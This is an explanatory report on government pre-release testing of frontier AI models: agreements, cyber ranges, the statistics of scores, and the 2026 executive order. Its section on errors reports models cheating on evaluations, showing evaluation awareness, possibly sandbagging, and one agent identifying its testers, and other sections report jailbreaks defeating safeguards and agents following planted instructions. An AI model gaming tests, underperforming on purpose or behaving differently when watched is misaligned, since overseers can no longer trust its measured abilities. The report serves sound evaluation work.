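Small gaps in this table mean very little. In CAISI's cyber test, the scores of 32.5% and 35% correspond to 13 and 14 challenges out of 40. The institutes expressed uncertainty as a standard error, which is the standard deviation of the task scores divided by the square root of the number of tasks. If each challenge counts as either solved or unsolved, the standard error for 13 out of 40 is about 7 percentage points, nearly three times the gap between the two scores.

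The biology results depended heavily on whether the model had tools. CAISI used multiple-choice questions from LAB-Bench, a public benchmark of practical research tasks that human experts had also answered. Without tools, the model did significantly worse than the experts on all but one type of question. With bioinformatics tools, it did better than the experts on questions about DNA and protein sequences. UK AISI did not publish its biology findings.

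CAISI tested the safeguards with publicly available jailbreaks, which worked in most cases. UK AISI also used some private ones and found that testers could routinely get around the safeguards. NIST noted that earlier research had found similar weaknesses in other companies' models.

Anthropic received the initial findings before it released the model, and the public got the results on 19 November, four weeks after the release. The institutes warned readers not to treat the results as a sign of whether the model was "safe or appropriate for release". They expected users to discover techniques that the testers had not had time to try. They had also spent much less on running the model than it would have cost to pay a person for the same work, so a determined user with a larger budget might have got more out of it.

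The institutes then jointly tested OpenAI's o1 before its release on 5 December 2024, according to NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model*. They also published a technical report on that test, dated the same month (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024). They had reported on both companies' models within about four months of the first agreements.

### What the company and the public learn

The company gets the findings and can use them to change its product. NIST calls these changes "voluntary product improvements". In September 2025, it reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had made security improvements as a result of CAISI's work.

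The public can learn about a test from the government or from the developer's system card, a document released with a model that describes its abilities, risks and testing. System cards may describe such tests only briefly, as two from 2024 show. Anthropic's *Claude 3 Model Card October Addendum* states that the two institutes jointly tested the new Claude 3.5 Sonnet before deployment and that METR assessed it separately. OpenAI's o1 system card states that the institutes evaluated "a version of the o1 model" and that their results were "not included in this report". Readers had to find the results in the institutes' own report.

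In 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it had given the government GPT-5.5 for national security testing before the public release, according to Mediafax. The confirmation does not cover how long the testers had the model, whether its safeguards were on or what the testers found.

Such details matter more now because CAISI has stopped publishing its research, as the Associated Press reported in November 2026. Members of Congress had begun asking in August why it was no longer releasing reports on AI systems. Without those reports, the developer largely decides what the public learns about a government test of its model.

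CAISI's best-known figure is the more than 40 evaluations it had completed by May 2026. If the count began with the August 2024 agreements, it averages about two evaluations a month. The total is difficult to interpret. NIST gave it right after a sentence about tests before release, assessments after release and "other research", so it is not a count of unreleased models, and officials did not list the models. An evaluation could mean a few days with one benchmark or a long investigation by several agencies. The total also doesn't show how well CAISI examined any particular model, or how often a company delayed a launch or strengthened a safeguard because of the results.

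### What the agreements leave out

NIST's announcements don't mention any duty to wait for CAISI's results before releasing a model. As far as is publicly known, a developer could start selling a model three days after giving CAISI access, even if the testers were still revising their prompts. Companies that want useful feedback have a reason to allow more time, but they decide whether to do so. The separate voluntary review in the June 2026 executive order gives the government up to 30 days.

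NIST has not announced any test score that would require a company to hold back a model or add safeguards, and the 2024 disclaimer shows that the testers avoided giving even an informal verdict. *US to Evaluate Upcoming Models* noted that the administration had not disclosed any controls it expected to impose in response to results.

CAISI's right to publish is less clear. The institutes published unflattering results about Claude 3.5 Sonnet's safeguards, so the original agreements allowed at least that. Nobody except the parties knows whether Anthropic could have objected, or whether the renegotiated agreements have different confidentiality rules. Publishing the memoranda with commercial details removed would settle the question without revealing anything about a model, and CAISI could do this.

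### Why companies sign and what they risk

In public, the companies mostly cite the government's expertise. Microsoft already tests its own models, but its chief responsible AI officer, Natasha Crampton, said that CAISI adds "technical, scientific and national security expertise" (Gold, *Microsoft, Google and xAI will let the government test their AI models*). This is a good reason, because a company can hire excellent chemists and hackers but ordinarily can't look up what intelligence agencies know about the people who might misuse its model.

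Companies also have an interest in who does the testing. When OpenAI signed its agreement in 2024, its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that it was important for such testing to happen "at the national level", as quoted in SC Media's *OpenAI, Anthropic to give model access to NIST’s AI Safety Institute*. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI, Anthropic Agree to Work With US Institute on Safety* (2024) noted that the agreements came during a growing push for regulation, including a controversial AI bill in California. OpenAI took a similar position in August 2026, when it said it had asked the administration to put the Commerce Department's specialists at the centre of any cyber testing, according to Khaleej Times' *Meta, Anthropic, Google, OpenAI to meet Trump officials about AI safety testing* (2026). The testing can still be worthwhile, but signing an agreement is weak evidence of a company's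 commitment to safety, because a voluntary arrangement with technical experts is easier for a company to accept than a set of different state laws or a licensing system.

Anthropic signed its renegotiated agreement during a serious dispute with other parts of the government. The Defense Department had designated the company a supply chain risk in March 2026, after Anthropic refused to lower its guardrails on autonomous weapons, and two lawsuits were still unresolved in May, according to Tom's Hardware. The agreement kept a technical channel open between the company and the government. It could also let evaluators from the Defense Department, which is a member of TRAINS, test Anthropic's unreleased models.

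A company that signs an access agreement risks leaks. An unreleased model is a trade secret, and even its test scores could show a competitor how far ahead the developer is. The more agencies take part, the more people could leak the information. Publication is also a risk, since few companies want the government to report that publicly available jailbreaks defeat their safeguards.

Theft of a model's weights could do much more damage than theft of a tester's login. Someone with a stolen login could use a version of Heron without safeguards until the company noticed and closed the account, but someone who stole the weights would have a permanent copy. The government seems to recognise this danger in the separate review under the June order. Submitted models are to stay in high-security environments with detailed access logs, according to Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private.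 Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (2026). Comparable rules for CAISI's own agreements are not public.

Giving the government early access to a model could delay its launch even if the company has no duty to wait. Suppose CAISI tells Heron's developer two days before the launch that the model can break into hospital systems. The executives could still launch, but they could no longer claim that they didn't know, and a court might later ask why they went ahead. Some companies might see that as a reason to hand over the model late or not at all. But it also gives executives a reason to take the warning seriously, which is one of the main benefits for the public.

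### Meta and other developers

NIST's announcements name five participating companies: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Meta, which develops the Llama and Muse models, was the only holdout among the major US developers as of 24 June 2026, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *The US is pressing Meta to let it review its AI*, which cites the New York Times. Tom's Hardware overlooked Meta when it concluded that May that every major American frontier developer took part.

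Meta spokesman Francis Brennan said of an agreement with CAISI, "We hope to sign the agreement soon," as quoted by Quartz (2026). In early August the White House invited Meta, Anthropic and OpenAI to a meeting about the cyber tests under the June order. The invitation shows that Meta was talking to the administration, but not that it had signed a CAISI agreement, which is part of a different scheme. Irregular, an independent company, also runs cyber evaluations for Meta, according to Cyprus Mail's *Meta AI model hacks company during cybersecurity test* (2026).

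The same article reports that officials told developers the planned cyber tests would not cover open-weight models, such as Meta's Llama and Nvidia's Nemotron. This exemption applies to the June order's scheme, and NIST has announced no similar exemption from CAISI's agreements. Early access is especially valuable for open-weight models because a company can't recall the weights once people have downloaded them, so it has to act on any serious problem before release. If CAISI found such a problem in a model like Heron after an ordinary launch, the developer could still add a filter or switch the model off.

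The administration had not disclosed which companies had agreed to join the June order's review by August, when the non-profit Protect Democracy requested their names in its *Combined FOIA Requests* (2026). The access agreements that NIST has announced do not include foreign developers, so CAISI generally has to wait until those developers release a model before testing it, as it did with DeepSeek's.

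## How a cyber capability test works and what its result can show

Once an access agreement gives government testers a model, they must decide what it should attack and how to interpret its score. The clearest public example of such a test is The Last Ones, a cyber range (a simulated computer network) built by UK AISI, in which a model must complete a 32-step attack. In April 2026, UK AISI reported that Claude Mythos Preview had done so in 3 of 10 attempts.

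### One test from start to finish

Testers begin by choosing a threat. Suppose CAISI is worried about a small criminal gang that has bought a stolen login to a hospital's network but doesn't know how to get any further. CAISI would test whether Heron, an invented model, could carry out the rest of the attack. A foreign intelligence service already employs skilled hackers, so for that threat CAISI would test how much faster Heron makes them.

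Engineers then build the task, a simulated hospital network with some weaknesses and a protected database at the far end. A human expert should try it first. If the expert can't reach the database, the task may be broken, in which case testers couldn't conclude anything about Heron from its failure. The expert's time also gives a rough measure of difficulty.

Next, the testers decide what Heron can use. It needs software that carries out its commands and reports the results, a set of ordinary hacking tools, and a budget, usually set in tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes. These choices are part of elicitation, the work of bringing out what a model can do. A model that fails with 10 million tokens may succeed with 100 million, so a score means little unless the budget is reported with it.

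The testers run the task several times, resetting the network after each attempt. Models generate text partly at random, so Heron might find a useful password in one attempt and get stuck on a printer in the next.

Software can do most of the scoring by checking whether Heron retrieved a secret string from the database and how many steps it completed. People still need to read the records of the test, because Heron may have got the string in a way that would not work in a real hospital.

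Finally, someone compares the result with a threshold, preferably one that the testers wrote down before the first attempt. If they choose it afterwards, they may be tempted to set it just above Heron's score.

### What each kind of test measures

Hacking involves several skills, and a model can be much better at one than another. The main kinds of test separate them roughly as follows:

| Test | What the model does | What a high score leaves open |
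|---|---|---|
| Question set | Answers questions about security | Whether it can act on its knowledge |
| Capture the flag | Breaks into one prepared system to find a hidden string | Whether it can link many such steps |
| Vulnerability discovery | Looks for flaws that nobody has pointed out | Whether it can turn a flaw into an attack |
| Exploit development | Builds an attack from a flaw it has been given | Whether it could have found the flaw |
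| Cyber range | Attacks a simulated network from start to finish | Whether it can beat a network's defenders |

Capture-the-flag tests are popular because they are easy to score and can be run in large numbers. UK AISI has 96 short cyber tasks of this general kind, at four levels from "technical non-expert" to "expert", and uses 70 of them for comparisons with older models. Only eight of those 70 are expert tasks, which typically need more than ten years' experience, according to UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. No model could complete an expert task before April 2025. A year later, Mythos Preview succeeded on such tasks 73% of the time.

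ExploitBench, a public benchmark from Carnegie Mellon University, tests how well AI models can exploit 41 recent flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. For each flaw, the model gets a vulnerable copy of V8 and the patch that fixed it, then builds the most powerful attack it can. It can earn up to 16 "flags" per flaw, for steps ranging from crashing the program to running arbitrary code.

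CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) shows why the choice of test matters. On ExploitBench, Mythos Preview captured 57.2% of the flags and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 captured 40.7%. That gap is more than ten times its standard error, so Mythos Preview was clearly better at building exploits. On CTF-Archive-Diamond, a set of 285 difficult capture-the-flag challenges, GPT-5.5 scored 70.5% and Mythos Preview scored 65.6%. This gap is only slightly larger than its standard error and could easily be chance, so the result doesn't establish which model is better at those challenges.

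Vulnerability discovery is harder to score because nobody knows how many flaws a real program contains. If Heron reports nine flaws, an expert has to check each one, and even then the testers can't tell how many it missed. They can get a known number of flaws by planting them or using old software, but those flaws may have been described in the model's training data. Testers can also use a system they know well. For AISI's *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI*, the institute's engineers had models look for insecure settings in their own cloud platform.

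Commercial testers also use real systems. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* describes a test done with OpenAI in which Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, solved 34. With that many challenges, the difference is very unlikely to be due to chance.

### UK AISI's 32-step range

The Last Ones has about 20 computers in four separate parts of a network. The model starts inside the network, as if someone had already stolen a login, and has to take data from a protected internal database. Along the way, it surveys the network, exploits flaws, steals passwords, moves between computers and takes programs apart to see how they work. UK AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete the test.

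*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) groups the 32 steps into nine milestones. In the set-up it describes, the model works through a standard agent program with Kali Linux, a widely used collection of security tools. Each attempt can use up to 100 million tokens, far more text than a model can consider at once, so the program condenses the earlier record as the attack goes on.

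Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the range, completing all 32 steps in three of its ten attempts. According to UK AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, it averaged 22 steps across the ten attempts, while the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. The seven unsuccessful attempts therefore averaged about 18 steps, more than half the total, although the steps are not equally difficult.

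In May, UK AISI tested a later checkpoint (a newer saved version) of Mythos Preview. It finished the first range in 6 of 10 attempts, and GPT-5.5 finished it in 3 of 10. UK AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports these results and also covers a second range, Cooling Tower, designed around industrial control equipment. The first version of Mythos Preview had failed Cooling Tower, but it got stuck in the ordinary office part of the network, so UK AISI learned little from the failure about the model's ability to attack industrial machinery. The later checkpoint finished Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts.

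The newest published results are in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (July 2026, updated in August), which reports a joint test of a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Kimi K3 finished The Last Ones once in ten attempts and reached step 17 on average. The most capable American models averaged 28.5 steps. By then, four publicly released closed-weight models had finished the range, the best of them in 6 and 7 of 10 attempts. UK AISI's later posts, up to late October, include no newer result on this range.

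A real company's network would usually be harder to attack than The Last Ones, which has no security staff watching for intruders and no software that blocks them. A model loses no points for setting off alarms. The engineers also built in a route to the database, whereas a real attacker can't be sure that one exists. UK AISI therefore limits its conclusion to small, weakly defended and vulnerable company networks that an attacker has already got into, and says it cannot tell whether Mythos Preview could attack well-defended systems.

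The finding is still serious because many hospitals and small companies have weak defences. UK AISI plans to add defenders and monitoring to its ranges. It also expects models to do better with more than 100 million tokens, so its figures could understate what a patient attacker would achieve on the same network.

### What ten attempts can show

A score of 3 out of 10 doesn't mean that Mythos Preview's true success rate is 30%. If it were 20% or 45%, three successes would still be an unremarkable result. A confidence interval gives a range of rates that fit the data reasonably well. For small samples, the Wilson interval is a good choice. With *n* attempts, an observed success rate *p* and *z* = 1.96 for 95% confidence, it is:

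(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

For 3 out of 10, this works out as (0.492 ± 0.343)/1.384, or about 11% to 60%. The same formula gives these intervals for the published results:

| Model | Completed the range | 95% interval for the true rate |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 1 of 10 | 2% to 40% |
| Mythos Preview, first version | 3 of 10 | 11% to 60% |
| GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | 11% to 60% |
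| Mythos Preview, later checkpoint | 6 of 10 | 31% to 83% |
| Best result in the Kimi K3 assessment | 7 of 10 | 40% to 89% |

The intervals for the two versions of Mythos Preview overlap a great deal, but overlap alone doesn't prove that the versions are equally good, so it is better to compare them directly. Together they finished 9 of 20 attempts. If they were equally good, a split at least as uneven as 3 and 6 would occur by chance about 37% of the time. The jump from 3 to 6 is therefore weak evidence that the later checkpoint is better, though it may well be, and it did finish a second range that the first version couldn't.

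The same calculation gives about 2% for Kimi K3's single success against the best model's seven, so that gap is probably real. It gives 58% for Kimi K3 against the first version of Mythos Preview, so the completion counts can't show that the Chinese model was worse than the one that had alarmed Washington three months earlier. Step counts use more of the information in each attempt, and Mythos Preview led on that measure, 22 to 17.

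A score of zero is easier to misread. Suppose Heron fails all ten attempts. If its true success rate is *p*, the chance of ten failures in a row is (1 − *p*)¹⁰, which falls to 5% when *p* is 1 − 0.05^(1/10), or about 26%. So ten failures can't rule out a success rate of about a quarter. A gang that used a model with that rate once on each of five similar networks would have a 78% chance of getting into at least one.

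To rule out a success rate above 5% with the same confidence, Heron would have to fail 59 times in a row. UK AISI put the cost of a full attempt at roughly $85 for Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, so 59 attempts would cost about $5,000. Newer models can cost more, and someone has to read the records, but computing costs alone are a poor reason to stop at ten attempts when a government has to decide whether a model is dangerous.

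Small samples can easily put a model on the wrong side of a threshold. Suppose Heron counts as dangerous if it finishes at least three of ten attempts. If its true success rate is 40%, it will fall below the threshold about 17% of the time. If its true rate is only 20%, it will reach the threshold about 32% of the time. A developer that could ask for a second test after a bad result would have an even better chance of getting a result below the threshold.

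Whoever sets the threshold has to decide whether it is worse to miss a dangerous model or to flag a safe one. If missing a dangerous model is worse, the tester can use the top of the interval and treat Heron as over the threshold until the data rule that out. If the threshold were 20%, ten attempts could never clear a model under this rule, because a model that failed all ten could still have a success rate of 26%. Outsiders can't check how the government handles this in the June 2026 review because its threshold is classified.

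Some capability thresholds can't be judged from a test score. OpenAI's "Critical" level for cyber capability, as described in Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, can apply to a model that finds unknown flaws in well-protected systems and builds working attacks on them without human help. A model could finish The Last Ones in all ten attempts and still not meet that description, because the range lacks such protection.

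The intervals also cover only chance variation on one network. Ten thousand attempts at The Last Ones would give a very precise success rate for that range, but a hospital network with different software might be much easier or harder to attack. To estimate how much success varies between networks, testers need more ranges.

### How fast the scores are rising

UK AISI estimates the trend from its shorter tasks because it has many more of them than ranges. It measures a task's length by the time a human expert would need. For over a third of the tasks, this time comes from experts who were timed doing them, and for the rest UK AISI relies on expert estimates. It then estimates a model's time horizon, which is the task length at which the model would succeed 80% of the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the horizon was 16 minutes with a budget of 2.5 million tokens.

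In November 2025 UK AISI estimated that the horizon was doubling every 8 months, or growing a little under threefold a year. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months, or nearly sixfold growth a year. The February estimate stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any single model was left out. METR gets similar results for software tasks, with a doubling time that UK AISI calculates as 4.2 months.

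Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did much better than the February trend predicted. UK AISI could not tell whether these results were a one-off jump or the start of a faster trend, partly because its tasks had become too easy. Only six of the tasks take an expert eight hours or more. Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt, and GPT-5.5 did the same on five. When a model gets everything right, the test is saturated, so it can show that the model's horizon is long but not how long it is.

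UK AISI needs the token limit to compare models, because without it success rates are so high that it can't calculate a horizon. Every model gets the same budget, but the newest models benefit most from larger ones, so the limit lowers their results more than those of older models. The published trend may therefore understate how fast capabilities are growing for an attacker who is willing to spend more. UK AISI made the same point in a 2026 post on computing budgets, which found that raising the limits changes how fast frontier capabilities appear to advance.

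### Errors that more attempts won't fix

Weak elicitation makes a model look less capable than it is. When CAISI tested GLM-5.2 on mathematics, it used a prompt from the developer, Z.ai, that told the model how to lay out its answer. Scores were 5–10% lower without that prompt. A poor choice of tools could lower scores at least as much in a long hacking task.

In a 2026 exercise with seven models and 122 range attempts, UK AISI switched off the developers' cyber filters so that safeguards would not lower the scores. It also gave the models internet access, because a capable human attacker would have it. Internet access makes the test more realistic, but it also lets an agent reach real systems outside the test.

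Open access also lets the model look up the answers. CAISI distinguishes this from test questions leaking into training data, because an agent can look up answers even when the test is newer than the model. Its staff searched old test records and found models that had read published answers to public hacking challenges. In other cases, a model produced the effect the scoring software checked for without exploiting the intended flaw.

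By NIST's count, these shortcuts accounted for few of the successes CAISI had recorded, at least 0.3% on one benchmark and at least 4.8% on another. Attempts are much more common. UK AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* found them in every model it examined, and The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives rates from 7.8% of test runs for Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4. UK AISI reads the records by hand before it publishes a capability score and knows of no score that an undetected shortcut has raised, but it can't be certain. Asking the models doesn't help much, since their answers often don't disclose the shortcuts.

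A harder problem is evaluation awareness, when a model detects that it is being tested and behaves differently as a result. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, found that models misbehaved less when they detected a test. A year later, OpenAI still lists evaluation awareness as a limitation of its behaviour tests for GPT-6 Astra.

The finding is about behaviour and doesn't show that models hide their hacking skills, though in principle they could. Researchers call it "sandbagging" when a model deliberately does worse than it can, and UK AISI has compared ten methods of detecting it. It may also be easy for a model to work out where it is. In April 2026 UK AISI put an agent in a closed test environment with some precautions, but the agent still identified the institute by name and inferred who one of its operators was.

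If Heron held back every time, even a thousand attempts would give a precise but wrong estimate of its ability. Testers can make their networks more realistic, compare Heron's results with its performance on similar work elsewhere, or examine its internal workings if the developer allows it. For now, a low score is weaker evidence of a model's ability than a high one. Breaking into the database by the intended route shows that a model can do it, but a model that fails may have lacked the skill, had too small a budget or held back.

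### CAISI's tests of Chinese models

CAISI's most detailed recent reports are about Chinese models. It can run the open-weight ones on its own servers without anyone's permission. These are the cyber results from its main evaluations:

| Model | Report | Cyber result |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1, R1-0528 and V3.1 | September 2025 | Best US model solved over 20% more tasks than the best DeepSeek model |
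| DeepSeek V4 Pro | May 2026 | 32% on CTF-Archive-Diamond, against 71% for GPT-5.5 |
| GLM-5.2 | July 2026 | 39.3% on CTF-Archive-Diamond and 21.4% on ExploitBench |
| Kimi K3 (with UK AISI) | July 2026 | 32% on ExploitBench and 1 of 10 on The Last Ones |

Between the first two, CAISI also tested Kimi K2 Thinking, which Moonshot AI released in November 2025. NIST called it the most capable Chinese model at the time but only a modest improvement on DeepSeek V3.1.

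CAISI combines many benchmarks into one figure using a method from school exams. It treats each model as a student with an ability θ and each task as a question with a difficulty δ. The chance of success is 1/(1 + e^−(θ − δ)), so it is 50% when ability equals difficulty. CAISI finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the results, then puts the abilities on a scale where each 400-point increase multiplies the odds of success by ten.

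DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 on this scale and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. A gap of 460 points multiplies the odds of success by about 14, so on a task that DeepSeek's model would solve half the time, GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93% of the time. CAISI concluded that DeepSeek was about eight months behind the American frontier, compared with about two months based on DeepSeek's own figures.

CAISI attributes the difference in results to the choice of tests. It committed to nine benchmarks before seeing the results, and two of them used questions that were not public. DeepSeek chose which benchmarks to report. CAISI's design is clearly better for a comparison, but its cyber testing was limited to one benchmark, and it estimated DeepSeek's 32% score from a subset of the challenges.

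The eight-month lag also describes general ability across five equally weighted fields. For cyber skills alone, the lag seems to be shorter. On UK AISI's short tasks, DeepSeek V4 Pro matched a model released five months earlier, and GLM-5.2 matched one released four months earlier. CAISI also put GLM-5.2's cyber skills level with those of Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older. The two institutes used different tasks, so their agreement gives the four-month estimate some support. But on The Last Ones, GLM-5.2 was closer to seven months behind.

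These figures may still slightly favor the American models, because UK AISI did not try to find the best set-up for the Chinese ones and thinks it probably underestimated them a little. CAISI's limits were also tight, at 300 messages per ExploitBench task. The error bars don't cover every change in method. CAISI scored GLM-5.2 at 21.4% on ExploitBench, with a standard error of 0.9 points, but the joint report two weeks later gave it 24%.

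CAISI's comparisons of safeguards are more open to objection. For the GLM-5.2 report, CAISI tested the American models with their developers' filters on, as customers would find them, and the Chinese models without any added filters. The comparison is fair for a company that downloads GLM-5.2 and runs it on its own computers, but not necessarily for someone who uses it through Z.ai's website. CAISI also found, independently of this comparison, that GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious requests in its cyber set but never refused any of ten tasks that involved building an exploit step by step.

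The 2025 DeepSeek report attracted the strongest criticism. It found that an agent based on DeepSeek's most secure model was 12 times as likely as the American frontier models to follow malicious instructions planted in the material it was working with. When testers used a common jailbreak, the same model answered 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* quotes Commerce Secretary Lutnick as saying that "American AI dominates" and that relying on foreign AI is "dangerous and shortsighted".

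In *The Demonization of DeepSeek*, the software developer Hartford called the report "a political hit piece disguised as science" and objected that it contained no evidence of backdoors or spyware. He is right that being easy to hijack is different from having a backdoor. A badly protected agent can follow an outsider's instructions even if nobody at DeepSeek intended it to. Lutnick's language also made CAISI harder to trust as a neutral tester. But Hartford's complaint about motives doesn't show that the 94% or the 12-fold difference is wrong.

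CAISI's later reports include findings favorable to Chinese models, which is some evidence that it doesn't publish only what suits the administration. It found that DeepSeek V4 Pro was cheaper to use than the closest American model on five of seven benchmarks, whereas in 2025 it had presented cost as a DeepSeek weakness. It also reported that no attack on GLM-5.2 succeeded in the hijacking test with publicly available attacks, where DeepSeek's older models had done badly.

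## The 2026 executive order and its review of up to 30 days

Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, formally adds cyber tests to the release process for some American AI models. Section 3 gave federal agencies 60 days to build a classified test of models' hacking ability and design a voluntary review around it. A developer that takes part can find out whether its model counts as a "covered frontier model" and let the government examine it for up to 30 days. The developer can also help choose the trusted partners, the organisations that get the model before general release.

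The framework for this review is unpublished, and most reported details of it come from unnamed sources, so they are much less certain than the order's wording.

### What Section 3 provides

Clause (a) makes the Treasury secretary, the NSA and CISA responsible for a classified process that measures advanced cyber capabilities. They must maintain the process as well as develop it, which is sensible because models become too capable for hacking tests within months. The order does not specify most of what a tester would want to know, such as which tasks the models attempt, their token budgets and whether the developer's filters are on.

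The same officials set the threshold for a covered frontier model. The threshold does not depend on the computing power used in training or the size of the company.

The order is unclear about what the NSA's director decides. The sentence "Such a determination shall be made by the Director of NSA" comes right after the passage about setting the threshold, and it could refer to choosing the threshold, applying it to a particular model, or both. Officials share their assessments with developers only "as appropriate", so a company might learn that its model is covered without learning why.

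Clause (b) describes optional steps that a developer "would be able to" take under the framework. The developer can ask the government whether a model still under development is covered. If it is, the developer can give the government access to it, subject to rules on confidentiality, security, intellectual property and the risk of insider leaks. The developer can also work with officials to select the trusted partners.

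Clause (c) says that the order does not create a mandatory licensing requirement. As Just Security points out, the administration could not lawfully have created such a requirement without relying on an existing statute, which the order doesn't do, or getting Congress to pass a new one.

But clause (c) limits only Section 3. Another part of the order preserves agencies' existing authority under other laws, and the Commerce Department used export controls against two Anthropic models ten days after the signing. The order also creates no legally enforceable rights, so a developer could not sue the government for breaking the order's promise of confidentiality, although a separate agreement might give the developer that right.

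### Thirty days before partners get the model

Under the order, the government's access to models comes up to 30 days before developers "plan to release such models to other trusted partners". The word "other" suggests that the drafters thought of the government as the first trusted partner. Many accounts wrongly say that the period comes before public release. King & Spalding's *White House Issues Executive Order on AI Innovation and Security*, a law firm's summary, describes the access as "up to 30 days before public release", and Forlini (2026), in *White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, makes the same mistake.

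Suppose the developer of Heron, the invented model from earlier sections, plans to give it to a dozen makers of hospital software on 31 March and sell it to the public on 30 April. Under the order, the government's access could start on 1 March, 60 days before the public release. If the 30 days ran before the public release instead, access would start on 31 March, the same day the hospital software makers get Heron.

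The two readings give the same date only if the developer skips the partner stage. The order doesn't set a length for that stage, which could last a week or several months.

The order also sets a maximum of 30 days but no minimum, so a developer could offer the government a single week. The period depends on when the developer plans to release the model to partners, so planning that release for an earlier date shortens it.

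The correct reading is mostly good news for the public, because it means more time between the first government test and general release. But the hospital software makers may have to wait up to a month for a tool that could find flaws in their products.

### How 90 days became 30

The administration considered several stronger versions before June. Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) reported on 5 May that officials had briefed Anthropic, Google and OpenAI on early plans. Some officials wanted the government to have first access to new models but no power to block their release. The White House's cyber office was separately working on a plan to require the Pentagon to test models for safety before federal, state or local governments used them. Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models* cites reports that an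 early unsigned draft of the order would have made the review mandatory.

The draft that leaked later in May already made the review voluntary, but access could start up to 90 days before a model's wider release. Trump was due to sign that draft with technology executives beside him but abruptly decided not to, according to Gizmodo's *Here's the Executive Order on AI That Gave Trump Cold Feet*. The order he signed in June was almost the same apart from the change to 30 days, according to a comment in the LessWrong discussion *Trump signs executive order for AI testing prior to frontier*. The commenter, who opposed the order, considered the change a very small concession.

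David Sacks, a venture capitalist and former White House adviser, called the same change "a game changer". He argued that companies could now take part without delaying a release, because the review could run alongside their other preparations. Federal News Network's *AI executive order sets stage for new cybersecurity directives* (2026) also quotes him as saying that the 30 days are calendar days. The law firm A&O Shearman described the result as a compromise between officials worried about national security and officials opposed to regulation (*White House issues executive order on AI and cybersecurity*).

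Sacks's argument is right if a developer still has a month of work to do before giving the model to partners. But officials have reportedly asked companies to submit models that are nearly ready to launch. The more finished a model has to be when the review starts, the less work the company has left for those 30 days, and the more of that time is delay.

Opponents had argued in May that the government didn't need a new scheme. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank in Florida, pointed out that CAISI already tested models before release. It supported a suggestion that companies share models with CAISI a few weeks before launch if the models have materially new capabilities. Section 3 has similar timing but differs mainly in giving the decisive role to an intelligence agency and letting the government help decide who gets the model next. The institute warned that any administration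 would eventually use such a choke point as a tool of political power.

Victoria Espinel, who heads the Business Software Alliance, a trade group for large software and AI companies, welcomed the order's "voluntary and phased approach" in TechTarget's *Trump AI order targets frontier model prerelease review*. The White House went further and denied on social media that it was overseeing AI models at all, saying such "government overreach" would chill free speech and innovation. That denial is hard to reconcile with Section 3, because a voluntary review can still be oversight.

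### What is known about the August framework

On 3 August an unnamed White House official said that the framework "was complete by the deadline" of 1 August, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*. The next day, officials held staff-level meetings with companies to go through it. Forlini's sources said that Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and various smaller companies attended, and Fortune's newsletter two days later also named Google.

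Accounts of the meetings conflict. Axios reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had already commented on a draft, while people familiar with the plans told Semafor that the same companies had not yet seen details. Both could be true if the final version differed from the draft. Fortune reported that the companies agreed to the arrangement, but the White House announced no agreements afterwards, according to Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The companies may have accepted the framework in principle, but there is no public list of participants.

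The order classifies the benchmark but not the framework. The White House official told Axios that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* then cited three unnamed sources as saying that the White House had no plans to publish the text. The framework was still unpublished on 13 October, according to Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026).

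The main points therefore have very different kinds of support:

| Point | Basis |
|---|---|
| The benchmark is classified | Text of the order |
| Access lasts up to 30 days before release to other trusted partners | Text of the order |
| Agencies finished the framework on time | White House official, not named |
| The framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art abilities that pose national security risks | Press reports |
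| The framework leaves out open-weight models | Unnamed sources |
| Companies should submit models close to launch | Press reports |
| Officials from several agencies run the review | Press reports |

A person familiar with the briefing told Fortune that officials had not clearly defined "state-of-the-art" or "national-security risk". These terms are also hard to reconcile with the order, which determines coverage only by a model's cyber capability. If the reports are right, a model could meet the classified threshold and still fall outside the review because its developer publishes the weights.

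The order does not exclude open-weight models. Axios could confirm only that officials discussed open models at the August meetings and that Nvidia staff took part. Even companies that work with open weights were unsure whether they could submit a model.

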